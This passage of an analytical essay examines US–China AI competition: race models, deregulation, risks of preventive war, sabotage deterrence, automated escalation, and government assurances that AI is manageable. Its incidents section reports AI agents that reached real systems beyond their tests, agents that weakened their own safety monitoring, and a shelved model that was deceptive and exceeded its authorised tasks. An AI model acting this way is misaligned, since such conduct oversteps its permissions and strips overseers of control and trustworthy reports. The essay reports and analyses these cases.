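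Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That overstates how quickly leads vanish, since Chinese models were still about half a year behind in 2026. But that lead is much shorter than the one Aschenbrenner wanted.

Abiri argues that good rules cost little and can even help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation, and studies of how emissions limits affect carmakers are little help in estimating how many weeks it takes to test a frontier model properly. If Abiri is right about AI, though, the race models are much less persuasive, because they assume that precautions slow a team down. If precautions barely slowed teams down, nobody would gain by skipping them, and governments that dropped safety rules to win would be making a mistake that the competition had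 not forced on them.

Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on someone being able to use the lead to take time for safety. Several competing companies hold America's lead over China. A laboratory six months ahead of its best Chinese rival may be only weeks ahead of another American one, and the shorter lead limits how long it can safely wait. Aschenbrenner expected the American laboratories to merge into a national project, which would solve this problem. Washington could also require all of them to take the same precautions. Without a merger or common requirements, a national lead adds little safety, and politicians who want to win the race often propose removing requirements of this sort.

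### Rules relaxed in the name of competition

American politicians repeatedly argued for fewer AI rules in 2025. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The European Commission's April plan for AI also stressed competitiveness and promised to make Europe a global leader.

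These cases show that people use rivalry to argue for weaker rules. But like the AI Action Plan, they are poor evidence that rivalry caused the weakening, because the industry already wanted weaker rules. The House ban also failed, so invoking China does not always work. Removing a rule makes a country less safe only if the rule was reducing some risk. A ban on future state laws would not have made any existing model more dangerous, though it could have stopped states from dealing with later ones.

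The effect may be more direct in military AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers use the supposed race with China to justify lower safety standards for military systems than engineers have long applied to other dangerous technology. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped develop methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit on risk, equivalent to 100 deaths a year per million people, during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union.

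His example shows that a country can set explicit safety limits in the middle of an intense rivalry. The comparison is imperfect because power stations mattered less to the arms race than bombs did. Governments have not agreed on any such limit for AI, so a developer can more easily accept extra risk without anyone else being able to prove it as readily.

### The incidents and the shelved model

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but Anthropic concluded that the models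 had also discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly.

The incidents prove that the most advanced developers do not fully control their systems, but not that racing is the reason. Haste may cause configuration errors, but careful organisations make them too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, had its own incident in July, when an Anthropic model it was testing acted against a real software project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reported no resulting harm. Commercial pressure does not explain why the institute gave the model internet access, although it may have affected how Anthropic trained the model.

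Some of the failures also look like problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI found agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that the company had no satisfying explanation. Racing could still have contributed by leaving less time for research, but showing that would require evidence about what researchers would have found with more time.

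Better evidence that racing caused these incidents would be a laboratory that shortened its tests after a rival's release, or internal messages in which managers accepted a known flaw because a competitor was close. The published accounts establish neither. OpenAI's reported failure to provide the promised computing power comes closer, because the company had committed that power to safety. But the pressure could have come from other American companies or from a shortage of chips. The models give good reason to expect that a close and hostile race makes accidents more likely, but the cases from 2025 and 2026 do not yet show that rivalry between the United States and China has done so.

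In September 2026, however, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether an AI acts as its developers and users intend. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and the Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Anthropic also accepted a limit on its own testing after its incidents, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

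The shelved release shows that competition does not force every developer to release whatever it has built, as the simplest version of the race argument claims. It is consistent with the formal models, in which a leader with a safety level of 0.25 still takes some precautions. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A laboratory would face a much harder choice if a flaw took a year to fix, customers were unlikely to notice it, and a rival was a month behind.

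## How AI competition could make war more likely

AI competition could also make both countries less safe by making war between them more likely, which is the other part of premise 3. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race to AGI or superintelligence could lead to war. A state might attack because it fears that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Two states might each expect to win because neither can judge the other's strength. Automated systems might also escalate a crisis before leaders can stop them.

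No AI race has yet caused a war between great powers, so the evidence comes from theory, the history of other weapons and a few simulations. Each path to war has several steps, some much less likely than others.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position later. A growing rival can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no authority above states can enforce that promise. For AI to cause such a war, a government would have to believe that advanced AI will give its owner decisive power and that a rival will soon have it. It would also have to believe that an attack could stop the rival's project and would be less dangerous than waiting.

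Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who wants to race to superintelligence should expect rivals to consider attacking. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumption, made by people who want the United States to race, such as Aschenbrenner, that superintelligence would give its owner power over every other state. It would then have to neutralise nuclear retaliation, because otherwise a nuclear-armed rival could still deter the winner. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their survival, just as Americans would see a Chinese one. China and Russia would have to act before the American project succeeded, while they still had a deterrent. They might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited.

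Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal a project of that size. China might hold off from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but that would require a very close race, without the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety. Tighter security at the laboratories does not solve the problem, because if China can't keep up by stealing American research, it has more reason to attack.

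A simple calculation shows how much depends on what a government believes. Suppose it considers domination by a rival and nuclear war equally disastrous. Let *q* be the chance that the rival's project leads to domination, *a* the share of that danger an attack would remove, and *w* the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. Attacking is better than waiting if

*w* < *aq* / (1 − (1 − *a*)*q*)

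If *q* is 20% and an attack would halve the danger, the government should attack only if it estimates the risk of nuclear war at below about 11%. With the same reduction in danger, that limit rises to 67% if *q* is 80% and falls to about 1% if *q* is 2%.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think that governments would put *q* low. Nobody has seen superintelligence, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computer research. But leaders' doubts would weaken and *q* would rise quickly if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The risk of nuclear war does not rule out an attack, since the United States took that risk over a change in the balance of power in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

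In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and concluded that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. That is plausible, because a state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons.

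The nuclear age provides some evidence for this view. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack in either case. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

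Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Players don't face the consequences of a real war, though, so the game is weak evidence of what real leaders would do.

War may be more likely to start in Taiwan than at an American or Chinese data centre. The United States and China already risk war over the island, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous. China could slow an American AI project by attacking Taiwan's chip factories, and its leaders might consider this less likely to start a nuclear war than a strike on American soil.

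### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The case for preventive war depends on the belief that AI could cancel out nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon rejects that belief in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power before nuclear weapons existed, but its arsenal now makes an invasion extremely dangerous, even for countries with vastly larger economies and armies. Fearon argues that even if AGI made the United States much richer than China, the United States still could not conquer China.

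To escape this situation, a state would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both very unlikely. A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps, many of them dependent on physical equipment, and nobody could rehearse it under realistic conditions. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 20 hidden launchers, its chance of destroying all 20 would be only 36%. The defender could reduce that further with decoys, or hide its submarines in large inland lakes.

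A perfect missile shield would also fail if the other side delivered its weapons without missiles. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate state could even smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory before a war.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can predict the limits of superintelligence, and repeat a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it, so he prefers to ask what even a very intelligent machine would struggle to do. His approach is more useful for judging the next several years, since factories, sensors and missiles will limit an AI's military power even if its ideas are brilliant, though it can't rule out a surprise.

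A false belief that a disarming strike would succeed could still be dangerous. In the same collection, Karl Mueller distinguishes the real strategic situation from what leaders believe about it. Fearon doubts that a leader would launch a planned first strike, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other might strike first. He also expects states to respond to any threat to their arsenals by building more weapons or changing how they deploy them, which could be costly and dangerous. AI competition could therefore make both countries less safe even if nuclear deterrence survived.

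### Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rivals' fear of each other's AI projects could keep the peace. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, a state would not try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this situation already exists, because data centres are vulnerable and states have strong reasons to stop a project that might let a rival dominate them or might escape everyone's control.

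A rival could start with spying, then secretly sabotage a model's training, for example by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power systems with cyberweapons, then bomb the data centre, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still damage the project.

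Under proposals to stop sabotage from turning into war, states would tell each other which responses they consider acceptable, build large data centres far from cities, and improve their cyberweapons so that they don't need to use missiles. Inspections could show which data centres merely run ordinary services. To protect secrets, AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules.

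A state can't sabotage a dangerous AI project it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, adds that there is no obvious threshold for an attack. The threshold is much clearer in nuclear deterrence, because a state normally knows when a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory. With AI, a government might have to decide whether a training run was dangerous before even the developer knew what the model could do.

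The same essay also argues that the threat is probably not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest if a project can move easily between sites. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that damaging one crucial training run might be enough, but a delay of a few months would not stop a determined rival.

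Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know that its rival is ready to sabotage its AI projects, yet they recommend methods that leave few traces and can look like ordinary faults. A developer that mistakes sabotage of a training run for bad luck has no reason to stop the project. If it wrongly blames a rival for an accidental failure, it may retaliate.

Whether the threat remains stable also depends on how technology develops. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that each side would need to be sufficiently able to observe and sabotage the other, and that governments could improve both abilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better AI surveillance might make secret sabotage impossible. States would then have to rely on threats to fire missiles at data centres, which would be much more likely to start a war.

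AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to some of these critics. It notes that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, and it treats threats against a bid for AI dominance as self-defence. Washington may see its own preparations that way, but Beijing would find American hackers inside its data centres and could not be sure they would act only against superintelligence. The preparations could therefore worsen the security dilemma that the threat was supposed to manage.

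*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a less aggressive approach, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new military capabilities. A country that could survive falling behind for a while would have less reason to attack a rival that was getting ahead.

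### When both sides expect to win

States can usually avoid the losses of war by making a deal that reflects their relative strength. Fearon showed in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* how disagreement about that strength can prevent such a deal.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. If both think the first state has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first state and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. Any deal that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. But if the first state thinks it has a 70% chance and the second thinks its own chance is 60%, they expect 60 and 50 from a war, and no division of 100 can give them both that much.

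AI could make rival governments more likely to disagree about who would win a war. AI systems are hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues note that tests of their abilities are often inaccurate. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's secret cyberattack had already disabled some of its systems. Each government might then reasonably expect to win, given what it knows.

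The same uncertainty can also make governments more cautious. Fearon points out that a commander who suspects that hackers have breached the army's systems will be less confident that any complicated operation will work. He thinks this could slightly favour peace if both sides are equally vulnerable. Uncertainty is dangerous when leaders ignore it or make optimistic guesses about what they don't know.

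Disagreement about strength is also less likely to cause a war that both sides expect to become nuclear. In the example, if the war would do more than 50 in damage to each state, both would prefer some deal to fighting, even if both were certain they would win. The danger is therefore greatest in a conflict that leaders think, perhaps wrongly, they can keep limited, such as a blockade or a fight over a small island.

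Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues that the long period before AGI arrives may be more dangerous than AGI itself, because neither side knows how capable the other's systems are or how the other will react to them. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while learning to live with nuclear weapons. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period, provided rivals could follow each other's progress through published tests, computing use and similar signs. Governments might also use AGI to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new sanction, and so avoid steps that could lead to war by mistake.

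Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away and that governments would have a moderate amount of information about each other's systems. The second assumption is more important, and a race threatens it most. Kreps acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress may lose an advantage if the other does not reveal its own. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy.

Even if both countries were open about their AI progress, more information would not always reduce the risk of war. If it showed that they were about equal, overconfidence would be less likely. But if it showed that one was months from a breakthrough that would give it a decisive lead, the other would have a stronger reason to attack.

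### Decisions at machine speed

Automation could cause a war that neither government wanted, even without superintelligence. If each side automates to keep up with the other, as in Scharre's example, both have less time to notice a mistake.

Miles Brundage uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems escalate before people understand what is happening. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Share prices largely recovered that day, but a government can't undo a missile strike. One system might mistake an exercise for an attack and fire, and the other side's system might respond within seconds. Even if humans had to approve each step, they could still contribute to the escalation by relying too heavily on the machines' advice. In 2025 Brundage saw no public sign that governments had done much to prepare for this danger, and warned that existing hotlines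 might be too slow.

Automation would be most dangerous if it extended to nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent for automating launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues think such a system might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state that feared a disarming strike could use it to make retaliation more certain, so AI competition could increase that fear and the temptation to automate. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of launch decisions.

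Machines might sometimes make better decisions than frightened or angry leaders. But they can miss things that people understand from context, and an enemy might manipulate them. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, who thinks that an AI designed on the assumption that opponents are perfectly rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

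A great-power war could also grow out of a smaller one. Kempkey and colleagues note that the superpowers backed opposite sides in many Cold War conflicts without going to war with each other. They attribute this partly to direct communication, hours in which to make decisions, and patrons' ability to distance themselves from what their allies did. Autonomous weapons could shorten that time and make that distancing harder. In their model, the chance that a smaller conflict becomes a great-power war depends on how often great powers get involved, how often their involvement leads to escalation, and how often they fail to defuse it. If governments defused 98% of these confrontations instead of 99%, the chance of war would double.

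However, a clash between machines would not start a major war by itself. Leaders would also have to decide that the other side meant to attack, or respond so forcefully that the fighting continued. If two drones destroyed each other over the sea, both governments would have good reasons to call it an accident. That would be harder if the machines had killed people, or if the governments had only minutes to decide whether more attacks were coming.

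In a war between the United States and China, a targeting error could hit a command post that also controlled nuclear weapons. The country that was hit would then have to decide quickly whether the strike was a mistake or the start of an attempt to disarm it.

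## Ontological security and the promise that AI is manageable

A government that competes over AI also has to talk to its own people about the dangers, and Premise 4 is that it tells them the risks can be solved. One motive is that frightened citizens may refuse to use the technology or vote out the ministers who promote it. Another, drawn from the theory of ontological security, is that a calm official account of AI may help citizens, and perhaps officials, keep a stable sense of who they are and how the world works. The same theory offers a reason why a state might hold on to a rivalry that endangers it.

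### Routines and basic trust

Most scholars of ontological security start from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who thought that nobody could cope with daily life while thinking about everything that might go wrong, such as an attack by a neighbour, a layoff or a tornado. Routines keep such possibilities out of mind. Someone who takes the same train to the same office every morning can assume, without thinking about it, that tomorrow will be much like today. Giddens called this confidence "basic trust", a term he took from the psychologist Erik Erikson, and compared it to a cocoon. This trust lets people set most dangers aside and get on with their lives, though it does not make them physically safer.

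Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, distinguishes uncertainty that people can handle from uncertainty that paralyses them. Someone who sees a 30% chance of rain can decide whether to take an umbrella, but someone with no idea what might happen, or what any action would lead to, can't weigh the options. She cites the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had graduate students break social conventions on a morning commute and at family dinners. The people around them first tried to explain the behaviour away. When that failed, they became upset and the interaction stopped.

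A continuous life story helps in a similar way, by connecting people's past actions with their present ones. *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics* (Kinnvall and Mitzen, 2020) treats both routines and life stories as ways of managing anxiety, which it distinguishes from fear. Fear has an object, such as a particular missile, and prompts people to fight or flee. Anxiety is unease about the future with no definite object, so it is harder to relieve.

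The political scientist Brent Steele applied the idea of a life story to states. Theories of international relations almost always concentrate on physical security, as Herrington (2013) noted in *Ontological Security in International Relations*, a review of Steele's book of the same name. Steele argued that states also try to act consistently with their idea of themselves. He used this argument to explain why states sometimes act morally, according to sicherheitspolitik blog's *Ontological Security*. Pratt (2017) summarises one of his cases, Britain's neutrality in the American Civil War, in *A Relational View of Ontological Security in International Relations*. Britain had some interest in helping the Confederacy, but doing so would have clashed with its liberalism and its opposition to the slave trade. A state's identity can therefore restrain it as well as push it to compete.

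### How a state can come to need its rival

Suppose two security-seeking states distrust each other and keep arming. After 20 years, neither knows what the other wants, but both know that if one builds a new missile, the other will too. This predictability lets officials make plans and know which dangers to worry about. Each state may still think of itself as peaceful, but its rival never treats it that way, and in time it takes on the role of competitor. Mitzen compares this to an aspiring actor who waits tables and, after ten years, has come to think of himself as a waiter.

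By then, ending the rivalry would make both states physically safer but would also take away the routines they relied on to know how to act. Mitzen thinks this is why long rivalries can continue despite good offers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union signed a treaty to remove medium-range missiles and began to withdraw from Afghanistan, and the United States at first saw such steps as tricks. Mitzen uses the Cold War to illustrate her theory rather than to test it, and the example also shows the limits of her claim. After 40 years of hostility, American suspicion may have been ordinary caution, and Washington did change its mind within a few years.

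A state that holds its routines flexibly can notice that a rival has behaved generously and revise its opinion. If it holds them rigidly, it treats them as goals in themselves, and evidence that the rival has changed only makes it more anxious.

A rigid rivalry is no longer a security dilemma in the strict sense, because states in a security dilemma prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Mitzen writes that states in a rigid rivalry, at a deep level, "prefer conflict to cooperation". Her theory therefore describes how a security dilemma might turn into a conflict that better information cannot end.

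### A limit for a technological leader

Imagine a country that has thought of itself for decades as the world's leader in technology. Its AI is half a year ahead of its rival's. The rival proposes that both countries limit the size of their largest AI training runs and let inspectors check. The leading country's experts agree that the limit would make their country safer.

The original stag hunt can show how identity might affect the decision. If *p* is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back was worth 4*p* on average and racing 2 + *p*, so restraint made sense if *p* was at least two-thirds. Now suppose that holding back also costs the leading state an amount *d*, because it would have to stop doing what makes it feel like the leader. Holding back is then worth only 4*p* − *d*, and the state should do it only if

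*p* ≥ (2 + *d*) / 3

If *d* is 0.5, the state needs to be about 83% sure of its rival, up from 67%. If *d* is 1, it needs to be certain. If *d* is above 1, it will race even against a rival it trusts completely, although it would be physically safer under the limit. Inspections can increase *p* but do not reduce *d*.

Officials would experience *d* as a loss of direction. One ministry reports every year on the size of the lead, another decides which chips to keep from the rival, and the laboratories ask for new power stations to stay ahead. Much of this work would lose its purpose under the limit, and everyone would find it easier to conclude that the rival's offer was a trick.

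How leaders describe the limit could change *d*. The Swedish Defence University's *Narcissism theory contributes to the understanding of great powers* (2021) summarises research by Linus Hagström, who identifies shame, pride, denial and humiliation as four kinds of story that great powers tell about their own greatness and weakness. Politicians could easily call it a humiliation to accept a rival's proposed limit. If their own country had announced the same limit first and invited others to follow, they could be proud of it, because writing the rules is also a form of leadership.

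One way to test whether identity influences a government is to see whether it accepts terms from a friendly country that it has refused from its rival. The test is imperfect, because a rival is more likely to propose terms that favour itself, so a government that cared only about physical safety would also be wary of them. A government might also refuse because the inspections are weak, because it wants to dominate its rival, or because companies that profit from the race have lobbied against a deal. Identity becomes a more plausible explanation if negotiators meet each of the government's objections and it keeps raising new ones.

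### Can a state have a sense of self?

A state has no childhood or nervous system, so it is not obvious that it can need a stable sense of self. In *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism*, Krolikowski (2008) is sceptical of theories that treat states as persons. Many theorists admit that the step from individuals to states is problematic, but they defend it as Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions in economics, by arguing that it produces hypotheses that the evidence supports.

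Mitzen replies that theories of physical security also treat the state as a person, with something like a body that can die. Yet a state can cease to exist without any of its citizens dying, as East Germany did. She adds that citizens need a stable society, including a sense of how their country differs from others, so their state will act as if it had the same need. Assuming that states have this need might also explain why American leaders as different as Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan reacted to Soviet actions with similar distrust.

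The East German example shows that both assumptions are shaky. The distrustful presidents all faced the same Soviet Union. The argument from citizens' needs is better because it does not require a state to have a mind, but it depends on what citizens care about. If most Americans would feel just as secure whichever country had the best AI model, losing the lead would do little harm to their ontological security. The loss would fall mainly on officials and executives whose work depends on being ahead.

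Researchers also have to infer a state's anxieties from what its leaders say, and politicians choose their words for effect. Pratt discusses a study that used ontological security to explain why Turkey and Japan were reluctant to apologise for past crimes. The study assumed that their leaders saw large benefits in apologising, but those leaders may have held back to please particular groups of supporters. Pratt would keep the theory and drop most of the psychology. In his version, people try to protect the social arrangements they act within, so a researcher can study how they do it without guessing what they feel. For AI, this would mean studying how agencies and companies respond when someone proposes to change the terms of the competition.

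A further objection is that the theory can explain any behaviour. Researchers can say a state is protecting its identity as a leader if it refuses a limit on AI, or its identity as a responsible power if it accepts. Mitzen concedes that the need for ontological security is a constant, so it cannot explain why states behave differently. The explanation has to come from how rigid their routines are. But if researchers infer that rigidity from a state's refusal to change, they cannot also use it to explain the refusal.

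Mitzen does suggest signs of rigidity that researchers could look for separately. She expects states with flexible routines to debate each other's motives and look for a way out of the rivalry, and states with rigid routines to do neither. By that standard, American policy on AI in 2025 and 2026 was not very rigid. Experts and officials argued openly about whether China was racing to AGI, and Washington let Nvidia sell China chips that the US government had previously blocked. American leaders may well have cared about being first, but they could still reconsider.

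Other critics say the theory is biased towards the status quo because it makes states look unable to change. Kinnvall and Mitzen answer that anxiety can lead to excitement and entrepreneurship as well as to paralysis or compulsive repetition. This makes the theory less pessimistic but harder to test, since it allows for almost any response. Rossdale (2015), in *Enclosing critique*, objects that the search for a stable self can hide the power relations behind it. For example, when American companies told Washington that the country had to stay ahead of China, they were helping to shape a national story from which they stood to gain.

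### What the documents promise

Despite these problems, several researchers have used the theory to interpret official documents. *When the Hegemon Seeks Ontological Security* (Çağataytekin and Barıştekin, 2025) applies it to the 2022 American National Security Strategy. Schmid and colleagues apply it to AI policy, and their study is the most direct evidence for premise 4.

The researchers began with a list of national AI policies kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and collected what government offices had published between 2015 and 2023. They then selected the most influential documents using other scholars' work and think-tank reports. The final set had 11 from China, 11 from the United States and nine from the EU. Six dealt specifically with military AI, and four of those were American. Two researchers each labelled passages by theme in half of the documents, and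 the team then discussed the ambiguities. They wanted to find out how governments described the relationship between people and AI, and what future they imagined.

Schmid and colleagues also drew on human–computer interaction, a field that studies how to design machines people can use and trust. Its researchers tend to treat distrust as a design problem, which engineers should solve by making systems easier to explain when users don't understand them and more reliable when they make mistakes. Schmid and colleagues found much the same attitude in all three sets of documents.

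All three governments presented AI as a way to meet people's needs. A 2018 Chinese report called it a "super assistant" that would free people from dull or dangerous work. The White House's science office warned in 2020 that avoiding AI because of possible harms could deprive the nation of its benefits, and that realising those benefits required public trust.

They also presented the risks as manageable, so readers who learn of a risk usually learn of a remedy too. In their account, officials could identify the dangers in advance, and better design, more testing and further research would deal with them. The White House's science office described some of the remaining problems as "technical hurdles that require more R&D".

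Third, they all viewed AI as a military and geopolitical capability. An American national security commission expected it to bring "enormous power" to the companies and countries that harnessed it. China's 2017 plan sought a "first-mover advantage", and the European Defence Agency wrote about Europe's "strategic autonomy".

Governments told their citizens that AI would be safe and centred on people, and also that the country had to keep up with its rivals in using it for war. Schmid and colleagues link the two messages because both present the government as the provider of security, which regulates the technology, spreads its benefits and defends the country. By repeating this in successive strategies, officials could reassure the public and also reassure themselves about their role.

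### How the three governments differ on risk

| | Risks it emphasised | How it proposed to make AI trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Loss of privacy, manipulation, decisions that nobody can explain, threats to personal autonomy | Human oversight, accurate and robust systems, users who can challenge or override a decision |
| **China** | Technical weaknesses such as fragility and unpredictability, with ethics treated partly as a matter of security | Research to make systems predictable |
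| **United States** | Systems that their operators do not understand, and the cost of adopting AI too slowly | Testing, training and better explanations of what a system is doing |

The EU was the most open about what could go wrong. Its expert group on AI admitted that explaining why a model reached a particular decision "is not always possible", and recommended other safeguards, such as keeping records that auditors can check. This candour suits the EU's view of itself as a power that writes careful rules and protects civil liberties. Discussing risks at length can therefore support the EU's identity even when it reveals gaps in the EU's knowledge.

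Chinese documents gave risks less space and used less emotional language to describe the disruption AI might bring. The 2018 Chinese report described future relations between people and machines as "harmonious and positive". American documents stood out for describing AI as a teammate, while those from the EU and China mostly described it as a tool. Schmid and colleagues take this as a sign that a country confident of its lead can accept a change in how people relate to machines without feeling insecure. They also write that the United States did not develop a specific framework for ethical problems. That seems too strong, since their own set of documents includes a Pentagon memorandum on putting "responsible" AI into practice.

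### How far the study supports premise 4

The study supports the claim that governments presented the risks of AI as manageable. It covers three very different political systems, and the American documents come from the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, so the message did not depend on one party or leader. But governments can call a risk manageable without promising to eliminate it. The EU's expert group, for example, did not promise that every AI decision would become explainable.

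Some of the documents are also doubtful evidence of what governments promised. The Chinese report that called AI a "super assistant" came from an institute at Tsinghua University, not from a ministry. Think tanks translated several of the Chinese texts into English, and they may have chosen those that mattered most to foreign security experts. Each researcher coded a different half of the documents, so some apparent differences between governments could reflect differences between the two researchers. The findings rest on quotations rather than counts, so they do not show how common each view was.

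The documents' dates are a bigger limitation. Only one of the 31 documents is from 2023, and it is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. All the EU documents are from 2021 or earlier. The study is therefore weak evidence of how governments have talked since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when frontier models became familiar to the public. Only other evidence can show what officials promised in 2025 and 2026, and whether anyone believed them.

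It is also unclear whether the governments were speaking mainly to their own people. Few citizens read national AI strategies, which are also meant for companies, officials and foreign governments. *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis, 2025), a dissertation, examines civilian AI strategies and papers on autonomous weapons from the United States, China, France and, in part, Germany. Bareis regards AI strategies as a mixture of policy and storytelling, in which governments set rules and spend money but also describe a wonderful future to win public consent. Schmid and colleagues emphasise what the three powers have in common, whereas Bareis finds competing national stories and thinks governments use hype strategically. Politicians present AI as an unstoppable force that a country must either embrace or be overwhelmed by, which leaves voters little to decide.

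The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva show how this can get in the way of managing a risk. Countries could not agree on whether such weapons already existed. In 2018 Germany proposed a definition under which a weapon counted as autonomous only if it could learn and "develop self-awareness". A ban based on that definition would not have affected any weapon in use. Russia complained that the discussions were "divorced from reality". Bareis thinks the confusion came partly from politicians' poor understanding of AI and partly from their strategic interests.

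If Bareis is right, officials may not believe their own assurances. Premise 4 could still be true, since it concerns what governments tell people. But a government's motive affects how long it will keep offering reassurance. A government that uses reassurance as a tactic can drop it when warnings become more useful, for example to win support for a larger defence budget. One that needs the story for its own sense of order would find it harder to give up.

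Schmid and colleagues cite a study by Anna Nadibaidze, who examined Russian claims about AI as part of the country's search for recognition as a great power. Russian leaders continued to describe their country as a future leader in AI after invading Ukraine in 2022, although the gap between that ambition and Russia's abilities had become more obvious. These claims are more about national strength than safety, so they offer little evidence of how Russians view the risks. But they show that a government can sound confident about AI for years without the means to do what it promises.

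### Can people feel safe while the danger grows?

Schmid and colleagues end by warning that when governments seek ontological security through their AI policies in a competitive world, this "may lead to a less physically secure world". They rely on Mitzen's point that a dangerous routine can still be comforting. A government publishes a strategy that promises to manage the risks and explains why it must keep up with its rivals. Its citizens recognise a familiar pattern and feel that somebody is in charge, but a rival reads the same strategy as a plan to get ahead in military AI.

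This could happen, but the study does not show that it has. Schmid and colleagues did not ask citizens how the documents made them feel, so they cannot tell whether the reassurance worked. They also did not measure accidents, weapons or the risk of war. They infer their claim about physical security from Mitzen's theory and the competitive language in the documents. The claim is consistent with premise 3 but adds no independent evidence for it. To show that the policies made anyone less safe, researchers would need to find that a rival responded to them or that developers took fewer precautions because of them.

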